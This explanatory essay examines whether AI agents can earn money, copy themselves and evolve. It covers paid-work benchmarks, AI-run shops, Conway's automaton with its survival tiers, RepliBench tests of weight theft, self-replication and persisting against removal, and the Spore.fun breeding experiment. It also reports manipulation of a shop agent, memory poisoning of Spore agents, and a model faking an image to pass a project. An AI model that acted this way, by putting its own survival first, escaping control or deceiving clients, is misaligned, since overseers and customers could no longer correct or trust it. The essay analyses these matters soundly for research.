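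An agent can also keep its best code and prompts secret, for example by running them in a TEE, but then investors can't read them either. A TEE can prove which program is running, but that reassures only people who already know what the program does. An independent auditor could inspect the code and vouch for it, though a small agent might not be able to afford one. Competitors may also eventually work out a secret method by studying the agent's results.

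### Licences that delay copying

Uniswap's developers tried to delay copying of version 3 by releasing it in 2021 under a Business Source License, which let anyone read and test the code but required permission for commercial use. The restriction ended on 1 April 2023, according to The Block's *Developers will be free to fork Uniswap v3 protocol after BSL expires*.

The licence seems to have prevented forks of version 3 while it lasted. Cernera and colleagues noted in 2022 that all of Uniswap's forks were copies of version 2, and attributed this to the licence. Within days of the licence expiring, forks of version 3 had attracted about $123 million in deposits.

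Uniswap Labs' *Uniswap v3 licensing* confirms that version 3 is now under the GNU General Public License. Anyone may use and change the code, but people who distribute a changed version must publish its source. This rule would do little to make agents share improvements. An agent that runs changed code on its own server isn't distributing it, so it can use the original's improvements without publishing its own. Any licence is also hard to enforce against a fork with no known owner, which is possible if the fork pays for its server in cryptocurrency.

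Even a licence that everyone obeyed would not let a small agent pay for much research. Suppose an improvement saves the invoice agent 5 cents an invoice, or $3 a day, and a licence keeps it from competitors for 30 days. The agent gains $90 from that head start. If the search for the improvement cost $22,000, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did, the agent would need 20 years to recover the money. A lineage of 250 such agents that shared the cost would recover it in 30 days, so large lineages can afford research whose results smaller competitors could get only by copying.

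## Can agents earn enough to survive and copy themselves?

The invoice agent's surplus of $8 a day is invented. Real agents have to find customers who will pay more than the work costs, and none of the six agents in OpenLife did. An agent can also get money from trading, gifts, or speculators who buy its token. A gift can keep an agent running just as well as a sale, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent does anything useful.

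### The Remote Labor Index

The broadest test of whether agents can do paid work is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in October 2025. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work, and include animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs, data analysis and web apps. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average price was $632.60.

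The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three evaluators compare this work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025), which introduced the test, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failures looked like a beginner's work, and others had missing files or videos that stopped early. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase came from a better setup, in which the newer agents could spend more on each project and a second agent criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out.

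The scores do not show whether an agent would make money, but the spending limits allow a rough estimate. This assumes the agent attempts every project, earns the average price when the client accepts the work, and earns nothing otherwise.

| Model | Projects passed | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
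| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

An agent that always spent up to its limit would lose money with two of these models and make about $3 a project with the third. It would lose the most with Fable 5, the model that did the best work. Actual spending was lower because most projects finished below the limit, but income might also be lower if the agents succeeded mainly on low-paying projects. Stronger models released since July may well change the result.

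On a $200 project that costs $50 to attempt, an agent breaks even if one client in four accepts the work. If the attempt costs $150, three in four have to accept it. A real agent would choose its jobs. The early successes were concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as sound effects, logos and reports, so an agent that specialised could do much better than the overall score.

To choose well, an agent must know when its work is good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models. With this judge, GPT-5.5's estimated pass rate was 17.9% of projects, almost three times the true figure. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom whose 3D model was badly malformed. An agent whose work nobody checks could send clients many such files, which would damage its reputation.

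Freelancing is also harder than the test in some ways. The RLI leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and agents taking it don't have to win the contract first. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) similarly argues that the tasks in the RLI and two other tests are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job.

### When the customer has the same model

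Better models do not necessarily make agents richer, because customers can use the models too. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). That range includes the RLI's median project. Clients who once paid for a poster or a translation now often make it themselves with a chatbot. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for all projects.

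New kinds of work have appeared, but they pay less. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13%.

Any agent whose main asset is a rented model has a problem, because its customers can rent the same model. Customers who can send their scans to the model for 15 cents will pay the invoice agent 40 cents only if it saves them trouble or makes fewer mistakes. Its notes on each customer's invoices might be worth the extra 25 cents, but a fork that offered nothing beyond the public code could charge little more than its costs.

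### Are long tasks still the obstacle?

Qu and colleagues doubted in April 2026 that agents could support themselves for long. An agent builds each step on its own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spoil everything that follows. They also noted that few tests measure income and costs together. The RLI measures cost savings, but it counts a failed project as saving nothing, whereas an agent that pays its own bills loses what it spent on the attempt.

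They give an example of an agent with real income, which wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or less than 10 cents a post. Qu and colleagues mention a cheap model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. A blogging agent that used it nonstop would spend $168 of its weekly income and keep about $32, if the website kept paying for posts produced at that speed.

The doubt about long tasks has weakened since then, at least for software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Length means the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.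 The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

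A 50% success rate is good enough for an agent that can check its own work, because it can retry until an attempt passes and deliver only that one. On average, it pays for two attempts. This works for a job such as fixing a program that comes with tests, but not for writing an advertisement, where the agent only finds out that it has failed when the client refuses to pay.

Models also do worse on the less tidy tasks that companies give them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style projections with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison may overstate the gap, since the projection comes from general benchmark scores and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible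 for anyone.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI tests. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

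On the RLI, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down music by ear. An agent looking for work in late 2026 therefore has more reason to avoid jobs whose results it cannot check than to avoid long ones.

### Shops run by agents

Running a shop tests skills that the RLI leaves out, including setting prices, ordering stock and dealing with customers. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the start-up Andon Labs let the model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude started with about $1,000 and had less than $800 after a month. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Later versions of the shop, with newer models and better tools, mostly stopped losing money.

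Customers who try to cheat the agent are a harder test. Andon and Anthropic put another machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where the staff quickly manipulated the agent into giving away much of its stock, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). An agent with its own wallet has the same weakness, and nobody replaces the money it loses.

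In April 2026 Andon opened a shop, Andon Market, run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Luna hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which Andon's founders thought unlikely.

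Luna had human help that a self-maintaining agent could not count on. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the company signed the lease and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Andon is also the legal employer of the shop's two full-time workers, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). At San Francisco's minimum wage, they would cost about $80,000 a year, so the shop's survival depends much more on rent and wages than on the price of running a model.

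Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon had opened more stores and cafés by June. A company can expand an experiment for research or publicity, so the expansion is not evidence that Luna's shop made money.

Agents have done better in simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, another Andon project, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and must deal with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, turned $500 into about $8,000. However, the simulation supplies the customers, and finding customers is one of the hardest parts of running a real business.

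### Living off trades

An agent can start trading within minutes and needs no clients, but a small agent has little money to trade with. The OpenLife agents' $15 a day comes to $5,475 a year. An agent would need an annual return of about 55% to earn that from $10,000. At a 10% return, it would need almost $55,000.

Agents that aim for very high returns can lose their money quickly. In late 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a public contest, Alpha Arena. After about two weeks, one model had gained 22% and another 5%, while the other four had lost between 30% and 63%. Two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck.

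### Truth Terminal's grant and token

Truth Terminal, the most famous program to have become rich, did so through gifts and speculation. It is a language model that posts strange jokes and philosophy on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, built it by training an existing model further on Ayrey's own conversations with AI. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across the account and sent it a grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. At $16 a day, the grant would keep the invoice agent running for more than eight years even if it had no customers.

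That October, an anonymous person created a token named Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, after a joke that Truth Terminal had been repeating. Truth Terminal promoted the token, and people sent large amounts of it to the program's wallet. GOAT's total market value briefly passed $1 billion in November, but the token then lost most of that value. The wallet was worth millions of dollars on paper, although selling all of its GOAT at once would have pushed the price down.

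Truth Terminal relied on Ayrey to screen its posts, control its wallet and keep it online, and somebody else launched the token. The program's jokes and enthusiasm attracted buyers, so it helped raise the money. But its income depended on attention, and a copy posting the same jokes would probably have attracted much less.

### Automaton

Conway Research's automaton, released in February 2026, is an attempt to build the whole life cycle at once. A person gives it a first instruction and some starting money. It creates its own wallet and pays for servers and language models in a dollar-pegged token. Its main supplier is Conway Cloud, which the same company owns.

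The automaton moves through four "survival tiers" as its balance falls. In the normal tier it uses a powerful model. When money is short, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks. In the critical tier it does as little as possible while it looks for income, and it stops when its balance reaches zero.

The cheaper model could make a small agent profitable. If the invoice agent had only 10 invoices a day, it would lose about 83 cents daily. A model that cost 5 cents an invoice instead of 15 would turn this into a surplus of about 17 cents, if the failure rate stayed the same. If the cheaper model made more mistakes, the agent might lose its last customers.

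An automaton can edit its own code while it runs, and it logs the changes. If it has enough money, it can start a child on a new server, fund the child's wallet and write the child's first instruction. BestHub's *Automaton* lists separate parts of the code for survival, self-modification and replication, including one that tracks lineages.

Every automaton also has a written constitution of three laws, which it passes on to its children. The first forbids harm and takes priority over the second, which requires the automaton to earn its living through useful work. The third forbids deception but lets the automaton keep its reasoning and code private from strangers.

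COAI's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* objects that the survival tiers give the agent a reason to put its own survival above these laws. An automaton in the critical tier seeks any income it can find, and a language model might interpret "harm" loosely. COAI bases this concern on research into deception by other language models, so how often automatons break their laws is still unknown. The constitution also offers little protection against forks, because anyone who copies the code can delete the constitution from it.

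Conway defines an automaton as an agent that needs no human operator. Conway's founder, known as Sigil, wrote that the company had bought more servers to make room for automatons. Conway Research's *automaton* therefore shows that the company expected more agents to run, but not that they were earning. If a hundred people each put in $50, their automatons would fill servers for a while even if none ever found a customer, and Conway would still be paid for the servers.

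No one seems to have independently counted how many automatons have covered their costs without a subsidy. Public wallets would help but would not be enough, because a customer's payment looks the same on the ledger as a top-up from the owner. Anyone making a convincing count would have to identify who paid and follow each agent for months after its starting money ran out.

### Copying onto new computers

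An agent that does have a surplus still has to turn it into a working copy. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that covers four abilities:

- *Obtaining weights*: getting a copy of the model's weights, for example by taking them from a protected server.
- *Obtaining resources*: getting money and computers, including by passing identity checks.
- *Replicating*: installing and starting a copy on another computer.
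- *Persisting*: keeping copies running for a long time, including when someone tries to remove them.

The best models of the time could do many of the separate steps, such as renting servers, writing programs that spread by themselves and copying weights out of weakly protected systems. They struggled to pass strict identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to over 60%. The institute still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen models try to replicate unprompted. Models have improved a great deal in the year since, so these results probably understate what they can do now.

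A self-maintaining agent also has an easier task than the one RepliBench sets. If it rents its model, it doesn't need to steal weights, and it can avoid some identity checks by choosing suppliers that accept cryptocurrency. An automaton doesn't need to hide, because its hosting company wants it to copy itself.

This leaves steady income from customers as the hardest requirement to meet. Outside money can hide a lack of customers for a while. A $50,000 grant would launch 416 children of the invoice agent at $120 each, enough to look like a thriving population, but without customers they would all run out of money after thirty days.

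## What happened when agents were made to breed by raising money?

Each agent in Spore.fun raised money by selling its own token to speculators, and none had customers. An agent whose token became valuable enough could launch a child with a token of its own. Marvin Tong, the founder of Phala Network, developed the experiment with colleagues there and opened it to the public on 25 December 2024. Phala rents out computers with TEEs, and the agents ran on those computers.

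Tong set out the aims in a launch essay, *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (2024). Tong argued that AI designed by people would share people's limits, so agents should create other agents, and a market should decide which of them continued. Tong hoped for millions of agents, each generation more capable than the last. The essay also warned readers not to invest lightly.

The fullest account of what happened next is *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), a four-month study of the experiment.

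### The rules

Spore.fun had ten "commandments", which the cryptocurrency writer 0xjs listed six days after the launch. Only AI may create AI, every agent must earn its own money, only successful agents may reproduce, and failures must delete themselves. The founding agent, also called Spore, was an unavoidable exception to the first rule. In practice, an agent's life had these steps:

1. The agent starts in a TEE with its own wallet and its own account on X. It creates a token on Pump.fun, a website for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain.
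2. It buys 10.1% of the tokens. It keeps 10% and gives the rest to ai16z, a group linked to the creator of Eliza, the free software that the agents run on.
3. It posts on X to attract buyers, and uses its holdings to pay Phala for the server.
4. If the token's valuation reaches $500,000, the agent sells enough tokens to raise 10 SOL, Solana's currency (roughly $2,000 at the time), and launches a child.
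5. The child creates its own token, keeps 10% and gives its parent 5%.
6. An agent that misses the target within a set time deletes itself, and any money left goes into a common fund. Hu and Rong give 14 days as an example of the limit.

The valuation is the latest price of one token multiplied by the total number of tokens. Pump.fun normally creates a billion tokens, so a price of $0.0005 gives a valuation of $500,000, even if buyers have paid in far less. The parent's 10% is then worth $50,000 on paper. If the child also reaches $500,000, the parent's 5% of the child's tokens adds another $25,000, for an outlay of about $2,000. Reproduction could therefore pay very well even if the child was no better than its parent.

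The agents' money came from people buying tokens, and the agents sold those people nothing else. Phala's own report, *Real Code for Real dAGI* (2025), still calls this arrangement "entirely self-sustaining" because the agents pay for their own servers.

### What a child inherited

Each agent had a file of settings, which Hu and Rong call its genome. The settings included how often the agent posted, the style of its prompts and the amounts of money at which it took certain actions. When an agent reproduced, the software copied this file and changed some of the values at random. Every agent used the same language model, which never changed.

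Tong's launch essay treated profit as a sign of good "DNA". That would be true only if an agent's settings affected the price of its token, and if children did better when they inherited settings that helped their parents. Hu and Rong do not measure either effect. They also describe the first two children, Adam and Eve, as having identical genetic code, so their settings could not explain any difference in their success.

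### Fourteen agents in five generations

Hu and Rong collected about 17,200 posts that the founding agent made on X between January and April 2025. Only 946 were original posts, and the rest were replies to other accounts. They also used Solana's public records of token launches, prices and payments, and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. Because the posts come from one agent, they can't be used to compare parents with their children. The interviews help explain how the system worked, but the developers had an interest in the project's success.

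The founder had 13 descendants:

| Generation | Agents | Children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Growth was fast at first. After six days there were three agents, with four more in preparation, according to 0xjs. The founder's token was worth $40 million in total, and the founder's own holdings were worth $4.3 million.

By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone. The founder was still running, but its tokens were worth only $1.1 million in total. Its wallet held $114,072, about 10% of that. Since the founder had kept 10% of its tokens at launch, most of that balance may have been its own tokens, which were as hard to turn into cash as Truth Terminal's GOAT.

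Tong had expected each generation to be stronger than the one before, but from the third generation on, the agents produced too few offspring to replace themselves. This doesn't prove that their settings had got worse, because the market for memecoins, tokens that trade on jokes and attention, slumped during the same months. A good agent launched then might have found fewer buyers than a bad one launched in December.

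### Hype and snipers

One developer told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that speculators put large sums into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed. Neither agent had done any work yet, so the buyers could not have been judging it and were probably betting on the founder's fame. In effect, a child inherited its parent's audience along with the settings file, and the audience may have mattered much more. 0xjs, otherwise hopeful about the experiment, thought Spore was mainly a hype token for now.

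The hype also attracted automated traders that the developers called snipers. Pump.fun raises a token's price with each purchase, so the first buyer pays the least. Snipers watched the wallets that paid for new launches, since wallet activity is public on the blockchain. When a parent launched a child's token, the snipers bought the cheap early supply in the same block, before ordinary buyers could react. This left the new token with little money behind it. One of the ten commandments required agents to be transparent in everything they did, which made the snipers' job easier.

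The developers tried several defences:

- *Seven launches at once.* The parent spread its money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary users complained, because the method penalised them too.
- *Launches in several stages.* The parent created one candidate after another and watched who was buying. It abandoned any candidate with suspicious early trading, and published the address of the token only when the buyers looked genuine.
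- *Reserved tokens.* On 31 December 2024 Tong announced a new procedure for Eve's children, according to ChainCatcher's *Phala Network founder* (2024). Approved contributors would get 65% of the tokens in proportion to what they put in, and 20% would go into a trading pool. The child would keep 10% and its parent would get 5%.

Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", but the only agent of that generation in the family tree is the founder, which outlived all the others. They are probably counting versions of the launch procedure, since Tong called Eve's procedure "fourth-generation" when only two generations of agents existed.

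People who locked up Spore tokens could vote on how the agents developed. Phala warned that an attacker could lock up a large amount just before a deadline, swing the vote and withdraw immediately. In early 2025, Phala announced a system that would count encrypted votes, so that nobody could see how a vote was going until it was over.

### Poisoned memory

The agents saved their exchanges from X and used them when writing new posts. Some users discovered that if they repeated an insult often enough, it filled an agent's memory and the agent began to repeat it. Hu and Rong compare this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into posting offensive messages within hours of its release.

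A self-maintaining agent needs some memory of its customers or audience, as the invoice agent does, and it cannot easily tell in advance which of them are hostile. The problem was worse for the Spore agents because their income depended on talking to strangers in public.

### Adam and Eve

Memory may also explain the best-known event of the experiment. A developer proposed letting people add "community DNA" to the next generation. Adam and Eve had started with the same code, but Adam posted that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve welcomed the idea.

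Tong set different rules for Adam's and Eve's descendants to reflect this disagreement. Adam's would launch on Pump.fun without protection from snipers, in the hope that a few would succeed spectacularly even if most failed. Eve's would accept suggestions from people, limit how much each person could contribute, and use the new launch procedure.

Hu and Rong call the split a form of "cultural speciation" and attribute it to two weeks of different experiences. They add that neither agent had intentions of its own, and that chance affected what the model wrote. The period must have been shorter than two weeks, because Tong announced Eve's procedure only five days after the founder's token appeared.

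Chance alone could explain the agents' different answers. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can give opposite answers to the same question even with the same memory. To find out whether memory made the difference, someone would have had to put the proposal to each agent many times, or give the same memory to several copies and compare their answers.

The two agents' posts affected their descendants through Tong, who read the posts and wrote different rules for each family, rather than through the settings file. By May 2025, no descendant in either family was still running.

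### What evolved?

Hu and Rong describe the contest with the snipers as a rapid "co-evolutionary arms race" and liken it to Tierra, a 1990s simulation in which self-copying programs evolved parasites and defences against them. But in Tierra the defences began as random changes in the programs' own code and spread because the programs that had them left more copies. The contest in Spore.fun was closer to the one between spammers and the engineers who write spam filters, because developers noticed an attack, wrote a defence and gave it to later launches. Hu and Rong call the first defence a "hastily-written" patch.

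The agents had little opportunity to improve. They all used the same model, their settings changed at random, and there were only 13 births to show which changes helped. Selection also acted on a valuation that mostly measured attention. If an agent with better settings appeared, a rumour or a sniper could easily have affected its token's price more than the settings did.

Hu and Rong leave open whether systems like Spore.fun could achieve open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms indefinitely. Simulations such as Tierra and Avida ran out of novelty, and an environment as varied as the internet might keep supplying it. They write that the agents' behaviour "points towards an incipient form" of open-ended adaptation. But all the founder's descendants were gone within five months of the launch, too short a run to show that new forms would have kept appearing. Their more modest point,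 that agents on the open internet meet dangers that a closed simulation leaves out, is well supported. The developers had not planned for snipers or for users who poisoned an agent's memory.

Phala makes much stronger claims to potential customers of its cloud service, telling them that Spore's agents evolve "without human intervention" and are more intelligent than human-designed systems. The patches contradict the first claim, and Tong was more modest about the second. In an interview published as FC Talk's *Dialogue DEV Marvin* (2025), Tong rated the agents' intelligence at 60 to 70 on an informal scale, about the same as a rival platform's agents. Tong suggested that teams of people could raise this to 80 or 90 by adding special skills.

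### X's rules and the kill switch

The TEE protected an agent's secret key but not its account on X. X allows an account 2,400 posts a day, with lower limits for each half hour. The founder averaged about 140 a day, so the daily limit probably didn't restrict it much.

Suspension was a greater danger. X bans automated accounts from posting duplicates or manipulating trends, and in April 2025 it introduced a policy against "inauthentic accounts, behaviors, or content". Accounts that post through X's programming interface must also have a verified phone number, which usually means a person has to help. An agent that lost its account would lose its main way of finding buyers for its token, even if its server and wallet still worked.

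The developers also had a kill switch that let them end any agent at any time. Hu and Rong conclude that the agents' independence was provisional. Anyone who bought a token was trusting both the code and Phala's developers not to use the switch.

### The project after May 2025

Spore was already changing while Hu and Rong studied it. In the February interview, Tong said that it could become a popular "launchpad", where teams with a good idea or product could issue a token through an automatically generated agent. People would then choose what to launch and improve the agents themselves. Tong also said that Spore's total value had peaked at about $80 million, and that this success had persuaded Phala to run it as a separate project.

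Almost all of that value disappeared. FX Empire's *Spore* gives a price of $0.000117 per token on 26 September 2025, and by 9 November FX Empire listed the token at $0.000075. With a billion tokens, the total value would have fallen from $117,000 to $75,000 in about six weeks. The later value is 99.9% below the peak and 15% of the valuation an agent needs to reproduce. If the founder still had its original 10%, its stake was worth about $7,500 on paper.

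In July 2026 *Spore*, an entry in The Grid's directory of blockchain projects, still described the project as active and its platform as live, but such entries are often out of date. Nobody seems to have reported a sixth generation or published evidence that the founder was still paying for its own server in late 2026.

### Breeding with other kinds of income

Later projects have tried to base reproduction on something more informative than a token's popularity. ETHGlobal's *Cambrian* describes one from a hackathon, a short programming competition. Five agents predict whether a price on Uniswap will rise or fall and trade on their predictions. After each generation, the system deletes the worst agent, and a language model combines the written strategies of the best two into a child. The description gives no figures for how results changed over generations.

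The agents in OpenLife had real budgets, but they did not breed. Masumori and colleagues report that no agent earned money outside an assigned task until day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of one agent's essays. At that rate, a breeding experiment without outside money would take far too long, which may be why the later experiments with data on births and deaths simulated the income.

### EternalSeedBox

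EternalSeedBox, described in Dogariu and Pouwelse's *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026), is the most detailed simulation of agents buying their own servers. Its agents are file-sharing servers that follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. Every 12 hours, each one checks its Bitcoin balance and decides whether to renew its lease or launch a child server. A server that is about to fail sends its remaining money to the richest server it can find. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real code against replicas of the Bitcoin payment network and a server marketplace.

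Children inherit one variable trait, called caution, which determines how much money a server must keep after paying for a child. The rule works out as

T = 60 × (1 + c)

where c is the server's caution, between 0.35 and 0.9, and T is the number of days of running costs it must have left. The first server had a caution of 0.5 and so had to keep enough for 90 days. Each child's caution is its parent's plus a small random change, and the system then moves the result a fifth of the way back towards 0.5. A parent at 0.40, for example, has children that average 0.42. Without selection, the population should therefore stay around 0.5.

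With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Less cautious servers reproduced faster when income was high. More cautious servers did not survive better when income paused, although Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected them to, so selection favoured low caution. Extra caution may not have improved survival because even the least cautious server had to keep enough money for 81 days of running costs after each birth, which would be enough to get through a short pause.

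This is much better evidence of selection on an inherited trait than Spore.fun provides, though it depends on the income the researchers chose to simulate. The developers also kept the power to change the whole fleet with one update, because each server checked for new code every minute.

### A market with a control group

*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents with different roles earn internal money by helping to solve tasks. In one run, the agents that carried out plans had many descendants, while those that wrote the plans or searched the literature had few. Earnings therefore affected which kinds of agent multiplied. But the agents' behaviour can also change over generations because of how the system rewrites them.

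In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds of difficult arithmetic. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. If it went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with a prompt that Claude had rewritten from the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt.

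One market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a piece of a word) the agent wrote. A third, neutral version had no money, and each round the system removed two agents at random and copied others at random.

| Version | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Text tokens per answer, first round | Text tokens per answer, last round |
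|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for text | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

These figures are averages over ten runs of each version. Spore.fun had no equivalent of the neutral version, in which accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection. That rise may have happened because Claude tends to add detail when it rewrites a prompt, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. Without the neutral version for comparison, someone might have credited selection with the whole 57-point rise in the market with fines. Selection did have an effect, since the two markets ended with significantly different accuracy from the neutral version.

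Accuracy collapsed in the market where text cost money, which had no penalty for mistakes. Agents that wrote less worked through fewer steps, so they got more answers wrong. All the final agents descended from a single founder in eight of this market's ten runs, but in none of the neutral runs.

After 25 rounds, the average agent in that market was still losing 60 units each round, because it wrote 160 tokens per answer and earned 100 units. The population stayed at 20 only because every replacement arrived with another 1,000 units that no agent had earned.

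## Is this natural selection or breeding?

Pilgrim and colleagues controlled reproduction, as dog breeders do, but they did not choose which trait would spread. Inaccurate agents took over the market that charged for text. In a market where investors fund forks, people likewise control reproduction without picking the traits that spread.

What the agents are likely to become depends partly on whether such a market is closer to breeding or to natural selection. Breeders can produce obedient animals because they stop disobedient ones from reproducing. Natural selection is not directed toward obedience, and it has produced many parasites and animals that steal from others.

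### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote them in full. In plain terms, they are:

- *Variation*: individuals differ in their form, working and behaviour.
- *Differences in reproduction*: different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
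- *Inheritance*: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

None of these mentions genes or living things, so they can apply to programs.

Forked agents differ from their parents almost entirely because a person, a language model or another program edits their files. In living cells, by contrast, new variation comes from copying mistakes. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most one mistake in ten billion letters of DNA after the cell has made its repairs. The text files that make an OpenClaw agent distinctive hold about 50,000 characters, so if computers made mistakes at the same rate, at most one copy in 200,000 would contain one.

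They also reproduce at different rates. The invoice agent needs 30 days to afford its first child, and the fork with the more expensive model needs 38.

Inheritance is harder to establish. Suppose ten invoice agents have an average surplus of $8 a day. The best five average $12 and the worst five $4, and only the best five can afford a child. If the best five earned more because their code is better, their children will also average about $12. If they were just lucky, perhaps because a large customer happened to find them early, their children will average $8, no better than the previous generation. Spore.fun may have been close to pure luck, whereas EternalSeedBox's servers inherited a trait that affected how fast they reproduced.

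Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The inherited trait must help cause the difference in reproduction, and inheritance must not itself push the trait in one direction. Copying by a language model may well violate the second requirement, and may have done so in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral market.

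Family trees can mislead, because lineages die out by chance even when no agent is better than another. In the same experiment, each population began with 20 founders. After 25 rounds of random removal in the neutral market, an average of only 6.7 founders still had descendants, and the largest lineage made up 32% of the population. Selection shows up as a difference from this baseline. In the market that charged for text, only 1.3 founders still had descendants, and the largest lineage made up 93% of the population. Both markets replaced about two agents a round, so faster turnover does not explain the difference. Nobody has such a baseline for real forks, so a lineage that dominates an agent market may simply have been lucky.

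### Growing, borrowing and learning

An invoice agent with money to spare could look for more customers instead of launching a child. Four instances that each handle 60 invoices a day have a combined daily surplus of $32. One instance handling all 240 would have $39.80, because it would pay the daily fixed costs of $2.60 once instead of four times. If one server can handle the work, growing is more profitable than reproducing, and a very successful agent might never have a child.

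Lewontin's conditions refer to parents and offspring, so it is unclear whether they cover an agent like this. Boudry and Friederich treat growth without reproduction, such as that of empires, as a marginal case of natural selection. Hendrycks uses a looser standard based on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes over time, which requires only that each version resemble the one before it. On this view, web browsers evolve even though they have no offspring. Chrome's developers changed it a little at a time, it gained users, and Microsoft eventually built its own browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology.

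*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports the broader view with a simulation in which things alter their environment in ways that cause it to produce more things like them. OpenClaw spread in a somewhat similar way. It didn't have to copy itself, because programmers found it useful and forked it.

Growth reduces the variation that selection needs, though. Four instances can try four versions of the code at once, and a bad version harms only a quarter of the business. A single large instance has to risk its whole business on one version or split its customers to test several.

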